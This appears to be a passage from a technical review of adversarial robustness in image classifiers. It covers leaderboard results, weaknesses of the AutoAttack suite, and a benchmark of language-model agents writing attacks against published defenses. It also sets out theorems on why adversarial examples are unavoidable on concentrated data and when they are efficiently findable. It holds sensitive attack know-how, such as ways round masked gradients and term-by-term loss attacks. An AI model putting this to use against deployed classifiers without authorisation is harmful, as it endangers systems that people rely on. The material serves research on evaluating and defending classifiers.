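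In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues used adversarial training on a very large scale to produce the leading network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It has 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 44.0% and 87.1% for the original network of Mądry and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the biggest training runs of this kind use 300 million different images, most of them synthetic, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026).

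*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a survey of 186 networks on the leaderboards, reports a best robust accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet at 4/255, with 78.8% clean accuracy. The network that achieved this is a large Swin Transformer, also from 2024. Its designers added MeanSparse, which removes small deviations of internal features from their averages, to an adversarially trained network.

The ImageNet figure may be too high. For a CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse, Bunzel gives 75.3% robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues list 73.1%. A stronger attack may explain the difference, since MeanSparse makes the network insensitive to small feature changes, which could mask gradients. If so, the ImageNet figure may need a similar correction. The newest network on the leaderboards dates from 2024, so there may be better ones that aren't listed.

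No leading entry appears to use a gradient penalty instead of adversarial training. None of the ten highest CIFAR-10 entries has a title that refers to one, and Bunzel describes all 186 networks as adversarially trained. The entry rules do not exclude penalized networks, which are deterministic and have usable gradients. The penalized Swin Transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues kept 51.6% accuracy under the same attack and budget, more than ten points below the ImageNet leader, but it is also a smaller network.

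The leaderboards also show that the 30 ImageNet entries are, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered photographs than the same architectures with ordinary training.

### What a fixed suite misses

AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks need gradients that point in a useful direction. When a defense rounds its input or switches units on and off abruptly, only Square Attack still works as intended, and it may not be strong enough alone. AutoAttack reduced the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy to 18.5%, which correctly showed that the defense was weak, but the tailored attack of Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to almost zero. The gap between AutoAttack and a tailored attack was even larger for "ensemble everything everywhere".

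Randomized defenses need a different version of the suite. APGD uses EOT with 20 random draws at each step. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. Croce and Hein dropped FAB because it stops at the decision boundary, where a new random draw can easily restore the correct label.

Habibi and colleagues used this version to test a network of artificial oscillators, units whose states rotate and pull neighboring units toward agreement. The network starts from random oscillator states and uses no adversarial training. They trained it first to predict one altered view of an image from another, then to classify. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy under attack was 76.6%, nearly three points above the leading entry on the RobustBench leaderboard. Without the prediction stage, its accuracy was 65.0%. An ordinary residual network with the same prediction stage had almost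 no accuracy under attack, so most of the measured robustness depends on the oscillators.

However, this test has greatly overestimated robustness before. DiffPure scored 71.3% under the same protocol, but only 39.5% after Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients. The oscillator network computes its gradients differently, so it may not have the same fault. Habibi and colleagues also checked for masking with black-box attacks, transferred images and longer PGD attacks. Still, 76.6% is an upper limit from a largely standard set of attacks, and an attack designed specifically for the oscillator network could lower it.

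Standard attacks can also fail on a deterministic network whose gradients are correct and non-zero. *Imbalanced Gradients* traces this failure to the way attacks combine several terms into one loss. For example, an attacker may try to increase

z_wrong − z_correct

which means raising the wrong class's logit and lowering the correct one's. Suppose that for a particular pixel the first term has a slope of +1 and the second, with its minus sign, has a slope of −10. The total slope is −9, so the attack lowers the pixel value. If the second term dominates like this at most pixels, the attack follows it almost everywhere and nearly ignores the wrong class's logit. It may then reach a point where the correct class's logit can fall no further, and miss an adversarial example that it could have reached by raising the wrong class's logit first.

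The margin decomposition attack splits the loss into its terms and attacks them separately before returning to the full loss. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that it did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defenses, though that count does not measure the size of the improvements. The result is relevant to gradient penalties because a penalized network could pass every check for missing, random or vanishing gradients and still have a loss that is easier to attack term by term.

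### How much the attacker's effort matters

AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at only one perturbation budget, and evaluators cannot easily tell how much lower a longer search would push it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to each image that fools the network. Sorting the images by the size of that change gives robust accuracy at every budget.

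They counted each forward or backward pass through the network as one query and built sets of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the attacks by repeatedly adding whichever option improved the results most per query on 17 networks, then checked the sets on 13 others. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so the extra queries cannot raise the measured accuracy.

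For l-infinity attacks at the standard budgets, going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.6 points on any of the 30 networks. On the 13 used for checking, AutoAttack was still stronger by 0.2 points on average. Under l2, the new attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 even with 4,000 queries, and with 12,000 they left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. Results under l1, a distance that adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, depended most on the number of queries.

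One of the 13 networks is an ImageNet network from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. It is probably one of their gradient-penalized networks, although Scionis and colleagues list every network as adversarially trained. The table gives this network's robust accuracy on 1,000 images.

| Distance and budget | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 53.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
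| l2, 3.0 | 20.3% | 16.8% | 15.7% | 15.5% |
| l1, 40 | 34.5% | 35.2% | 32.9% | 32.0% |

At 4/255, the network had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack of the ten ImageNet networks in the study, but by only 0.1 points. It came fourth over the whole range of l-infinity budgets. A network by Chen and colleagues, almost nine points behind it at 4/255, overtook it at larger budgets. If the first network was trained with a gradient penalty, this fits the earlier evidence that such penalties control the slope near an image better than the curvature farther away. AutoAttack's overestimate in the l2 row, 4.8 points, is also the largest in the study.

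Extra computing had these small effects on networks that ordinary gradient attacks already work against. Longer attacks had made a large difference against realistic image compression, whose loss surface is much rougher. Scionis and colleagues caution that the new sets cannot reliably test defenses that obfuscate gradients, because all the attacks in them use gradients.

### Attacks written by language models

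A language model that could read a defense's code and write an attack for it would combine the convenience of a fixed suite with the strength of adaptive attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested how well language models could do this without human help. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defenses with public code, but most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work. They kept 51 implementations from 46 papers, including defensive distillation, thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning and k-winners-take-all. They also added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published methods to make the code short and easy to follow.

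For each defense, the model receives the defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and may also receive the defense's paper. It must return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. The main result is the defense's remaining accuracy on these altered images. Carlini and colleagues also count an attack as successful if it brings accuracy below half of the clean accuracy.

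A perfect score by this measure may be impossible. The 51 implementations include at least six adversarially trained defenses, including the widely used TRADES. Published versions of all six keep more than half of their clean accuracy under AutoAttack. For example, the accuracy of TRADES falls from 84.9% to 53.1%. Breaking these defenses would require a much stronger attack than any in the standard suite, so some of the failures to break a defense reflect real robustness.

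When Carlini and colleagues simply gave a model the code and paper and asked for an attack, it broke none of the 51, even in eight attempts. They therefore wrote an agent program that guides the model through four stages: running the defense, making it differentiable, attacking with FGSM and extending that to PGD. With this help, the two strongest models of the time got these results:

| Model | Simplified defenses broken | Original defenses broken |
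|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | about 13% of 51 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (about 21%) |

The 13% figure is approximate because the paper gives the count as six in one place and nine in another. Both models did much better on the simplified code, but the newer model did worse than the older one on the simplified defenses and better on the original ones. Success on simplified code was therefore a poor guide to success on research code. These early 2025 scores do not measure what current models can do, because language models have become far better at programming since then.

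Many attempts failed before the attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 original defenses to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 successfully with FGSM and broke 11 with PGD. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures involved masked gradients. In one case, a model invented a gradient for an operation that had no derivative, basing it on the sum of the pixel values. The code ran without errors, but the gradient contained no information about how to fool the classifier. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found a way to repair them.

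## An impossibility theorem: classifiers on concentrated data

The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues limits how robust any classifier can be on concentrated data. If the classifier gets even a small fraction of ordinary inputs wrong, almost every input lies close to one it gets wrong. By contrast, an attack shows only that one network is weak, and the next defense might do better.

### Expansion, concentration and adversarial risk

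The theorem concerns a set of possible inputs, a distance between them and a probability distribution over them. Each input x has a true label c(x), and the classifier gives it the label h(x). The error region E is the set of inputs where these labels differ, so its probability, P(E), is the classifier's ordinary error rate. Mahloujifar and colleagues write b for the perturbation budget and use three definitions:

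- The b-expansion of a set A, written A_b, contains every input within distance b of A, including A itself.
- The adversarial risk at budget b is P(E_b), the probability that a random input lies within b of an error. At b = 0 it is the ordinary error rate.
- The concentration function α(b) measures how much probability can stay outside the expansion of a large set. It is the largest possible value of 1 − P(A_b) among sets A with a probability of at least 1/2.

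For example, if α(b) is 0.01, any set that holds half the probability lies within b of at least 99% of inputs. α depends on the data and the distance metric but not on the classifier. Data are concentrated when α(b) is close to zero even for budgets b far smaller than the typical distance between two inputs.

### The theorem and its proof

With Risk(b) standing for P(E_b), the theorem has two parts:

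1. If P(E) > α(b₁), then Risk(b₁) > 1/2.
2. If, in addition, α(b₂) ≤ γ, then Risk(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 1 − γ.

The proof of part 1 is by contradiction. Suppose Risk(b₁) is at most 1/2. Let S be the set of inputs farther than b₁ from every error, so that P(S) is at least 1/2. Now expand S by b₁ and call the result T. By the definition of α,

P(T) ≥ 1 − α(b₁) > 1 − P(E)

The probabilities of T and E therefore add up to more than 1, so the two sets overlap. Any input in the overlap is an error that lies within b₁ of some input in S. But S contains only inputs farther than b₁ from every error, which is a contradiction.

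Part 2 follows from part 1, which shows that the set of inputs within b₁ of an error has probability above 1/2. The definition of α therefore applies to this set, so expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out inputs with total probability at most α(b₂) ≤ γ. Every input in the expanded set is within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The only fact this proof uses about the classifier is the size of its error region, so h can be any function and its errors can be anywhere. The theorem guarantees that a nearby error exists, but not that an attacker can find it. Later work such as *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) derived efficient attacks for some kinds of data.

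### An example with 10,000 coordinates

Suppose an input consists of n independent coordinates, which may have different distributions, and the distance is the Hamming distance, the number of coordinates that differ. Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality by the mathematician Michel Talagrand, which holds for any set A:

P(A_b) ≥ 1 − e^(−b²/n) / P(A)

For inputs with 10,000 coordinates and a classifier with a 1% error rate, the right-hand side exceeds 1/2 once b is greater than √(10,000 · ln 200), or about 230.2. An attacker who may change 231 coordinates can therefore turn more than half of all inputs into errors. Reaching 99% of inputs takes at most √(10,000 · ln 10,000) changes, which rounds up to 304, or about 3% of the coordinates. By another inequality in the paper, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is at most 152 changes.

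Making the classifier more accurate improves these figures slowly, because the error rate appears only inside a logarithm. If the classifier makes one mistake in a million instead of one in a hundred, the guaranteed budget for half of all inputs rises from 231 changes to 381.

The number of coordinates matters much more. With 100 coordinates and a 1% error rate, the first figure is about 23, almost a quarter of the input, which is not a small change. With a million coordinates, it is 2,302, or 0.23% of the input. The budget grows with the square root of n, so its share of the input shrinks as n increases.

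Hamming distance counts the changed pixels but doesn't limit how much each one changes. An attacker who turns 231 of 10,000 pixels from black to white makes a visible mark, so these figures do not carry over to a budget of 8/255 per pixel. The pixels of a photograph are also not independent, since a photograph with independent pixels would look like static.

### Lévy families

The square-root pattern is common. A normal Lévy family, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy, is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, whose concentration functions satisfy

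αₙ(b) ≤ k₁ · e^(−k₂ · b² · n)

for some constants k₁ and k₂. By convention, the distance is usually scaled so that two random inputs are about 1 apart. Part 1 of the theorem then applies to any budget above

√( ln(k₁ / P(E)) / (k₂ · n) )

The budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For Hamming distance, undoing the scaling multiplies the budget by n, which gives the √n in the example. Independent coordinates form a normal Lévy family with k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1.

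To reach a risk of 1 − γ, the attacker needs a second budget of the same form, with γ in place of P(E). The paper's formula for the total puts both logarithms under one root, but its proof requires adding two separate roots. In the example, this general method gives 462 changes for 99% of inputs, while applying Talagrand's inequality directly gives 304.

Other normal Lévy families include the sphere, the Gaussian distribution, and the cube and ball with uniform distributions, all under Euclidean distance. Random permutations under Hamming distance also qualify, even though their coordinates are not independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that "natural" spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not, but their examples are all idealized mathematical spaces.

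A training set of m independent examples is a point in a space with m independent coordinates, so the same inequality yields attacks that tamper with training data. If a deterministic learning algorithm with 50,000 training examples has a 1% chance of misclassifying a particular test input, an attacker who sees the whole training set can raise that chance to 99% by replacing at most 679 of the examples with other correctly labeled ones.

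### Three earlier theorems

Earlier in 2018, three groups had proved similar results for particular kinds of data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied random points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if a classifier is wrong on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

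Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this is about 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, yet PGD, restricted to the inner sphere, found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

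*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) makes the more realistic assumption that a smooth function turns random Gaussian vectors into images, as image-generating networks do. If this function has Lipschitz constant L and no class covers more than half of the images, a change of length 2L is enough to alter the classifier's output on at least 83% of images. With suitably scaled data, a typical image has a length of about √d, where d is the number of entries in the random vector. If L is 1 and d is 10,000, the change is only 2% of the image's length.

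They also computed the bound for a generator trained on CIFAR-10, with d = 100. For any classifier, changing an image by at most a tenth of its length is enough to alter the answer for a quarter of the images. Actual attacks on an adversarially trained network needed changes of only 0.2% of the length for the most vulnerable quarter. The bound would allow a classifier about fifty times more robust than that network, so it explains little of the weakness attackers had found.

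*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies strings of n random bits, known as the Boolean cube. For 10,000 bits and a 1% error rate, about 117 bit flips are enough to turn half of all strings into errors, and 234 are enough for 99%. The corresponding bounds for any distribution with independent coordinates are 231 and 304. The paper's bounds are tighter because the error region that expands most slowly is known for the Boolean cube. An example is the set of all strings with very few ones. A random string has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so such a region with 1% of the probability contains the strings with fewer than about 4,884 ones. A typical string therefore becomes an error after about 117 flips. Any other arrangement of the errors puts them at least as close to most strings.

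All three proofs use an isoperimetric inequality, which identifies the sets that expand most slowly in a particular space. Mahloujifar and colleagues need only an upper bound on α, which is often provable without knowing those sets. Their theorem therefore extends the earlier argument to any concentrated space, including permutations and any distribution with independent coordinates, but its numerical constants are worse.

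### What the theorem implies for gradient-based defenses

The theorem applies whatever penalty is used in training, as long as its premises hold. A gradient penalty can change where the errors are, but for a given error rate, most inputs will still be near one. The same limit applies to every other defense, so the theorem is not evidence that gradient penalties work less well than other defenses.

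The theorem also does not show that any existing network has reached the limit. Finlay and Oberman's penalty made networks much more robust even though it slightly raised their ordinary error rate. Such improvements are possible because ordinary networks are far more vulnerable than their error rates make unavoidable. On concentrated data, the improvements would eventually stop unless the defender also made the ordinary error rate extremely low.

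### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Whether the theorem applies to a perfect classifier depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions in the literature, which compare the classifier's answer on the altered input x′ with different labels:

- Error region: the answer differs from the true label of the altered input, h(x′) ≠ c(x′).
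- Prediction change: the answer differs from the classifier's answer on the original input, h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- Corrupted input: the answer differs from the true label of the original input, h(x′) ≠ c(x).

The definitions agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label. Otherwise they can give opposite results. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether a string of 10,000 random bits contains more ones than zeros. The attacker may flip 130 bits, enough to change the true answer for about 99% of strings. The table compares the adversarial risk of a perfect classifier with that of a classifier that always answers "more ones".

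| Definition | Perfect classifier | Always "more ones" |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | 0% | over 99% |
| Prediction change | 99% | 0% |
| Corrupted input | 99% | about 50% |

The constant classifier has an input gradient of zero everywhere, so it satisfies any gradient penalty. It is also perfectly robust under the prediction-change definition, even though it is wrong half the time. Under the error-region definition, nearly every string is vulnerable, because a few flips change the true answer but not the classifier's output.

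Diochnos and colleagues found a similar gap for a classifier learned from data. In one of their tasks, the true label of a 100-bit string is "yes" only if 20 particular bits are all ones. Such strings are so rare that the 7,232 training examples usually include none, and a standard learning algorithm then learns to answer "yes" only if all 100 bits are ones. An attacker has to flip about 50 bits to change this classifier's answer. But flipping just the zeros among the 20 bits that matter, about 10 bits, changes the true label to "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

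The main theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues uses the error-region definition, which requires the classifier to be wrong about the altered input. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a perfect classifier, and the remedy for vulnerability is to make fewer ordinary mistakes. Their appendix proves a version for prediction change, which requires only that no single label covers nearly all the data. This version applies to perfect classifiers too, but its conclusion is weaker because the new prediction may be correct. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes the 2018 result in this second form, as a theorem that most points have a neighbor in a different class region.

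Experiments usually follow the corrupted-input definition, because an evaluator knows the original photograph's label and keeps it for the altered one. At the budgets common in image research, a person would rarely relabel the altered photograph, so *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the three definitions as nearly equivalent in practice. On concentrated data, however, the theorem may need budgets large enough to change the true label, as in the example with random bits. In that case, high adversarial risk in the theorem's sense is not the same as low robust accuracy in an experiment.

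### Do the premises hold?

The first requirement is an ordinary error rate above zero, or more exactly above α(b₁). Gilmer and colleagues showed that a classifier can sometimes avoid errors altogether. When they trained a simple network suited to the concentric spheres on an unlimited supply of points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, the same network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points but still had adversarial examples, so an error rate too low to measure may still be above zero. Image classifiers make far more errors. Even the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images.

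The data must also be concentrated under a relevant distance. For images, that usually means one that limits changes to those too small to alter what a person sees. This requirement conflicts with concentration of the dataset as a whole. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so five of them hold half the probability. Suppose no change within the budget b can turn a photograph from those five classes into one from the other five. Expanding the set of photographs in the first five by b then adds no probability, so α(b) is at least 1/2. The theorem would apply only to classifiers that are wrong more than half the time.

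Fawzi and colleagues similarly argued that if human vision resists small changes, then a smooth function of many random numbers cannot describe natural images. They also pointed out that their bounds limit the length of a change, not how visible it is.

The theorem can still apply to each class separately. The two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are 0.3 apart, so the data as a whole are not concentrated at distances below 0.3, but the points on each sphere are. If the photographs within a class were concentrated in the same way, a classifier with a non-negligible error rate on that class would have an error near most of the class's images, even if the classes were far apart.

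The bound for spheres need not hold for real data. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region by cutting off one end of the dataset along a direction in which the digits vary most. The region contained 1% of the digits, but its average Euclidean distance from the data was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The hypothetical region shows that a 1% error rate on MNIST does not by itself force errors to be as close to the data as they are in practice. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the bound for spheres as "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible".

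*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that, under the corrupted-input definition, a robust classifier exists only if at least one class puts almost all its probability into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. This condition is not sufficient, since two classes could occupy the same small region. But if every class has such a region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. It predicts each class throughout that class's region and in a margin around it. The proof does not show how to learn this classifier from examples.

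Pal and colleagues call data "concentrated" when they occupy a small volume, which is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a sphere, with one class packed around a single point and the other spread over the rest. A flat boundary between the classes gives a robust classifier, although points spread evenly over the whole sphere are a standard case of concentration of measure.

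Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images occupy small volumes. They fitted a box around each class in sets of seed photographs, food photographs and AI-generated pictures. As they raised the resolution from 32 to 96 pixels per side, the volume of the boxes fell at least exponentially with the number of color values. The estimates are rough, because each class had at most a few thousand original images and the researchers had to add many altered copies.

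These volumes undermine a related theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which covers even perfect classifiers but assumes that no class's probability density is too high. If data are spread evenly over a cube and a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, the theorem implies that a change of Euclidean length 1 can make the classifier misclassify over 99% of that class's inputs. With the densities that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated, the guaranteed percentage falls below zero, so the theorem gives no information.

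Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem makes no assumption about density, so it can still apply to data that occupies little volume. For example, the surface of a sphere has no volume, yet random points on it are concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also attacked 192 networks, including adversarially trained ones, and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as resolution rose. They leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from neural network architecture.

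## Theorems about attackers with limited computing power

The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues guarantees that almost every input has an adversarial example nearby, but an attacker still has to find it. A string of 10,000 bits has more than 10⁴⁷⁵ variants within 231 changes, far too many to try one by one. A defense that hides its gradients might therefore be safe in practice even if adversarial examples are unavoidable. Cryptography relies on this kind of safety, because an attacker could break a message encrypted with a short key by trying every key, but the search would take too long to be practical.

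Theorists usually call an attack efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Trying every combination takes exponential time, so it doesn't count as efficient. The question is whether there can be adversarial examples that no efficient attack can find.

### An attack that needs no gradients

For one broad kind of data, the answer is no. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, assume that an input has n independent coordinates, that the budget limits Hamming distance, and that the classifier has an ordinary error rate μ. They prove that a polynomial-time attacker can raise the error rate to any chosen level ρ below 1 by changing, on average, at most

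(2/μ) · √( n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)) )

coordinates. If μ and ρ stay constant as n grows, this number grows in proportion to √n, as in the existence theorem.

The attacker must be able to run the classifier on any input, look up any input's true label and draw fresh inputs from the data distribution. The attack does not use the classifier's scores, weights or gradients, so the theorem applies equally whether the gradients are accurate, noisy or missing. Looking up true labels is the least realistic requirement, since the attack needs them for many artificial inputs. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody note that a similar attack that aims only to change the classifier's answer needs no true labels.

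The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and keeps track of the chance that the finished input will be an error if the coordinates so far stay fixed and the rest take random values. To estimate this chance, the attacker completes the input at random many times and counts the errors. At each coordinate, the attacker follows a rule with a small threshold τ:

1. If some value would raise the chance of an error by at least τ, use the best value found.
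2. Otherwise, if the original value would lower the chance by at least τ, replace it with the best value found.
3. Otherwise, keep the original value.

The chance of an error starts at μ. After the last coordinate, no randomness remains, so the chance is 1 if the input is an error and 0 otherwise.

Each coordinate that keeps its original value under step 3 moves the chance by less than τ, and on average these coordinates do not lower it. Over n coordinates, such small random moves typically add up to no more than about τ√n. If τ is well below μ/√n, they will almost never add up to a loss of μ, which would bring the chance down to 0. Each replacement leaves the chance at least τ higher than it would otherwise have been. Since the chance cannot exceed 1, the attacker makes at most about 1/τ replacements on average. With τ at a fixed fraction of μ/√n (a little under a quarter for a target of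 99%), this limit is a fixed multiple of √n/μ.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted this method from attacks on coin-tossing protocols, in which n parties each send a message and the messages determine a random bit. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz had shown that an attacker who corrupts about √n of the parties can almost fix the bit. Their general attack takes exponential time, and the attacker cannot always choose which way to push the bit, because they must pick a party before seeing its message. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody let the attacker see each value before deciding whether to change it, and replaced the exact calculation with sampling.

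### Ten thousand coins

Suppose each input is a list of 10,000 fair coin flips, and the classifier is wrong whenever at least 5,117 of them are heads, which happens about 1% of the time. An attacker who knows which inputs are misclassified can cause an error by changing tails to heads. This takes at most 117 changes for half of all inputs and at most 233 for about 99%, in line with the bounds of Diochnos and colleagues for random bits.

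The sampling attack works without this knowledge. Before the first flip, the chance of an error is 0.99%, and making the first coin heads raises it by 0.026 percentage points. The attacker chooses heads because this increase exceeds τ, which Mahloujifar and Mahmoody set at about 0.002 percentage points for a target of 99%. If the estimates are exact, the attacker does the same for roughly the first 550 coins, about 275 of which were tails. By then the chance of an error is above 99.9%, and the attacker intervenes again only if too many later flips land tails. The attack makes more than twice as many changes as a typical sample needs, because the attacker decides about each coin without seeing the later ones.

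The proven guarantee is much weaker than this. For 10,000 coordinates, a 1% error rate and a 99% target, the formula allows about 46,000 changes, which is more than the number of coordinates. It gives a meaningful limit only above about 212,000 coordinates. The proof's bound on running time grows with the twelfth power of the number of coordinates, which is 10⁴⁸ for 10,000 coordinates. The theorem therefore shows that attacks on such data don't require exponential time, but it does not provide a usable attack. The gradient-free attacks that evaluators run on real networks work differently and need far less computation.

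### Smaller error rates

The formula divides by μ, so the guarantee becomes useless once the error rate falls to around 1/√n. The existence theorem doesn't have this problem because the error rate appears in it only inside a logarithm. In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Omid Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody closed this gap by having the attacker compare ratios instead of differences. Their attacker intervenes if some value would multiply the chance of an error by at least e^λ, or if the original value would divide it by at least that much, where λ is a small constant.

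The change matters when the chance of an error is already smaller than τ. A single unlucky coordinate can then reduce that chance to zero, and an attacker following the old rule does nothing because the drop is less than τ. The new attacker always prevents such a drop, because it is infinitely large when measured as a ratio. Very small chances take many samples to estimate, so the attacker gives up if the chance falls too far. Etesami and colleagues proved that it rarely does.

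With λ = √(2 · ln(1/μ) / n), the new attack makes at most about √(2n · ln(1/μ)) changes on average, twice the existence theorem's bound on the average distance to the nearest error. In the coin example, λ is about 0.03, and the attacker does not change the first coin because neither outcome would change the chance of an error by as much as 3% of its value. The table compares the guarantees for a 1% error rate, with a 99% target for the attacks.

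| Number of coordinates | Average distance to the nearest error | Average changes, Etesami and colleagues | Average changes, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | at most 152 | at most 304 | no useful limit |
| 1 million | at most 1,517 | at most 3,035 | at most 460,000 |
| 100 million | at most 15,174 | at most 30,349 | at most 4.6 million |

Etesami and colleagues also found efficient attacks for other distances. For normally distributed data, the l1 distance their attacker may need to move grows with √n, as in the Hamming case. Their l2 result is weaker because the attacker may need to move about n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, although an error exists within a distance that does not grow with n. Neither paper gives an efficient attack for l-infinity budgets, which most image experiments use.

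They also proved that two simpler kinds of attack can need exponentially many queries: those that choose every query in advance, and those that test only inputs within the budget of the original. Both results assume that the attacker learns only whether each tested input is an error. They do not apply to attacks that use a classifier's scores, because those attacks get more information from each query.

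The coin example shows why random search near an input is a weak way to find errors. Starting from 5,000 heads, an attacker can produce an error with 117 well-chosen changes, but flipping 233 coins at random has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing one. An evaluator who tries 100,000 random points near an image and finds no adversarial example therefore has very weak evidence that none exists.

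### Protection from digital signatures

For other data, computational hardness can protect a classifier. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) built a task in which efficient attackers fail but attackers with unlimited computing power succeed. They used digital signatures. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key.

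The construction starts with any task that has an accurate but vulnerable classifier. It adds to each input x a signature of x and the public key, which is written in an error-correcting code so that it can be recovered even if a certain fraction of its bits have changed. Each input has its own key pair. The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it passes x to the old classifier. If not, it refuses to answer, which counts as catching the attacker.

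An attacker who changes x needs a valid signature for the new version, and computing one without the signing key is infeasible. The attacker could generate a new pair of keys and sign the altered input with those, but replacing the public key would change more bits than the budget allows. Efficient attackers therefore cannot raise the error rate noticeably above its ordinary level. An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one is valid. Since signatures are short, replacing one changes few additional bits, and the new classifier is about as vulnerable to this attacker as the old one.

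Some systems cannot refuse to answer. A self-driving car, for example, has to react to a traffic sign even if the image looks suspicious. Garg and colleagues therefore built another task with two labels and no refusals. Inputs with label 1 contain many copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 contain many copies of an invalid one. The classifier answers 1 if it finds any valid copy. An attacker cannot turn a 1 into a 0, because spoiling every copy would exceed the attack budget, and can turn a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, but an attacker with unlimited time can forge a signature for every input with label 0, which is half of all inputs.

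These results do not contradict the theorem of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, because that theorem requires independent coordinates and a signature depends on the whole message. If their attacker changes part of x and keeps the old signature, the signature is no longer valid and the classifier refuses to answer. If the attacker instead completes the altered x with new keys and a matching signature, the result is too far from the original input.

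The same difficulty limits a more general theorem by Etesami and colleagues, which allows coordinates to depend on one another. There, each later coordinate takes a new random value that depends on the attacker's earlier changes. The attacker can still cause an error with few interventions, but the result may be far from the input the attacker wanted to alter. Because the pixels of a photograph depend on one another, the theorem does not yield an efficient attack on a given photograph.

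### Hidden gradients and proofs of hardness

Garg and colleagues support their security claim with a reduction, a proof that anyone who could efficiently attack the classifier could also efficiently forge signatures. The classifier contains no secrets, so the attacker can read all of its code. None of the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients in the ICLR 2018 study came with such a proof. The zero gradient caused by rounding the input shows only that ordinary backpropagation gives the attacker no direction to follow, and a noisy gradient shows only that a single sample is unreliable. BPDA and EOT solved these problems with modest extra computing, so the adversarial examples had never been hard to find.

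Signatures protect the signed inputs because, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method finds a valid signature without the key. The large number of possible signatures would not prove that finding one is hard. Random resizing and padding has 12,528 possible patterns, and Athalye and colleagues defeated it using only a sample of them.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues proved that if efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on a task whose inputs are easy to generate, then it is possible to generate logic puzzles that almost always have solutions, but that no efficient algorithm can solve. The search for an adversarial example can be written as such a puzzle because a proposed solution is easy to check, by measuring its distance from the original and running the classifier. These puzzles cannot exist if P = NP, so proving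 this kind of robustness without any assumption would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

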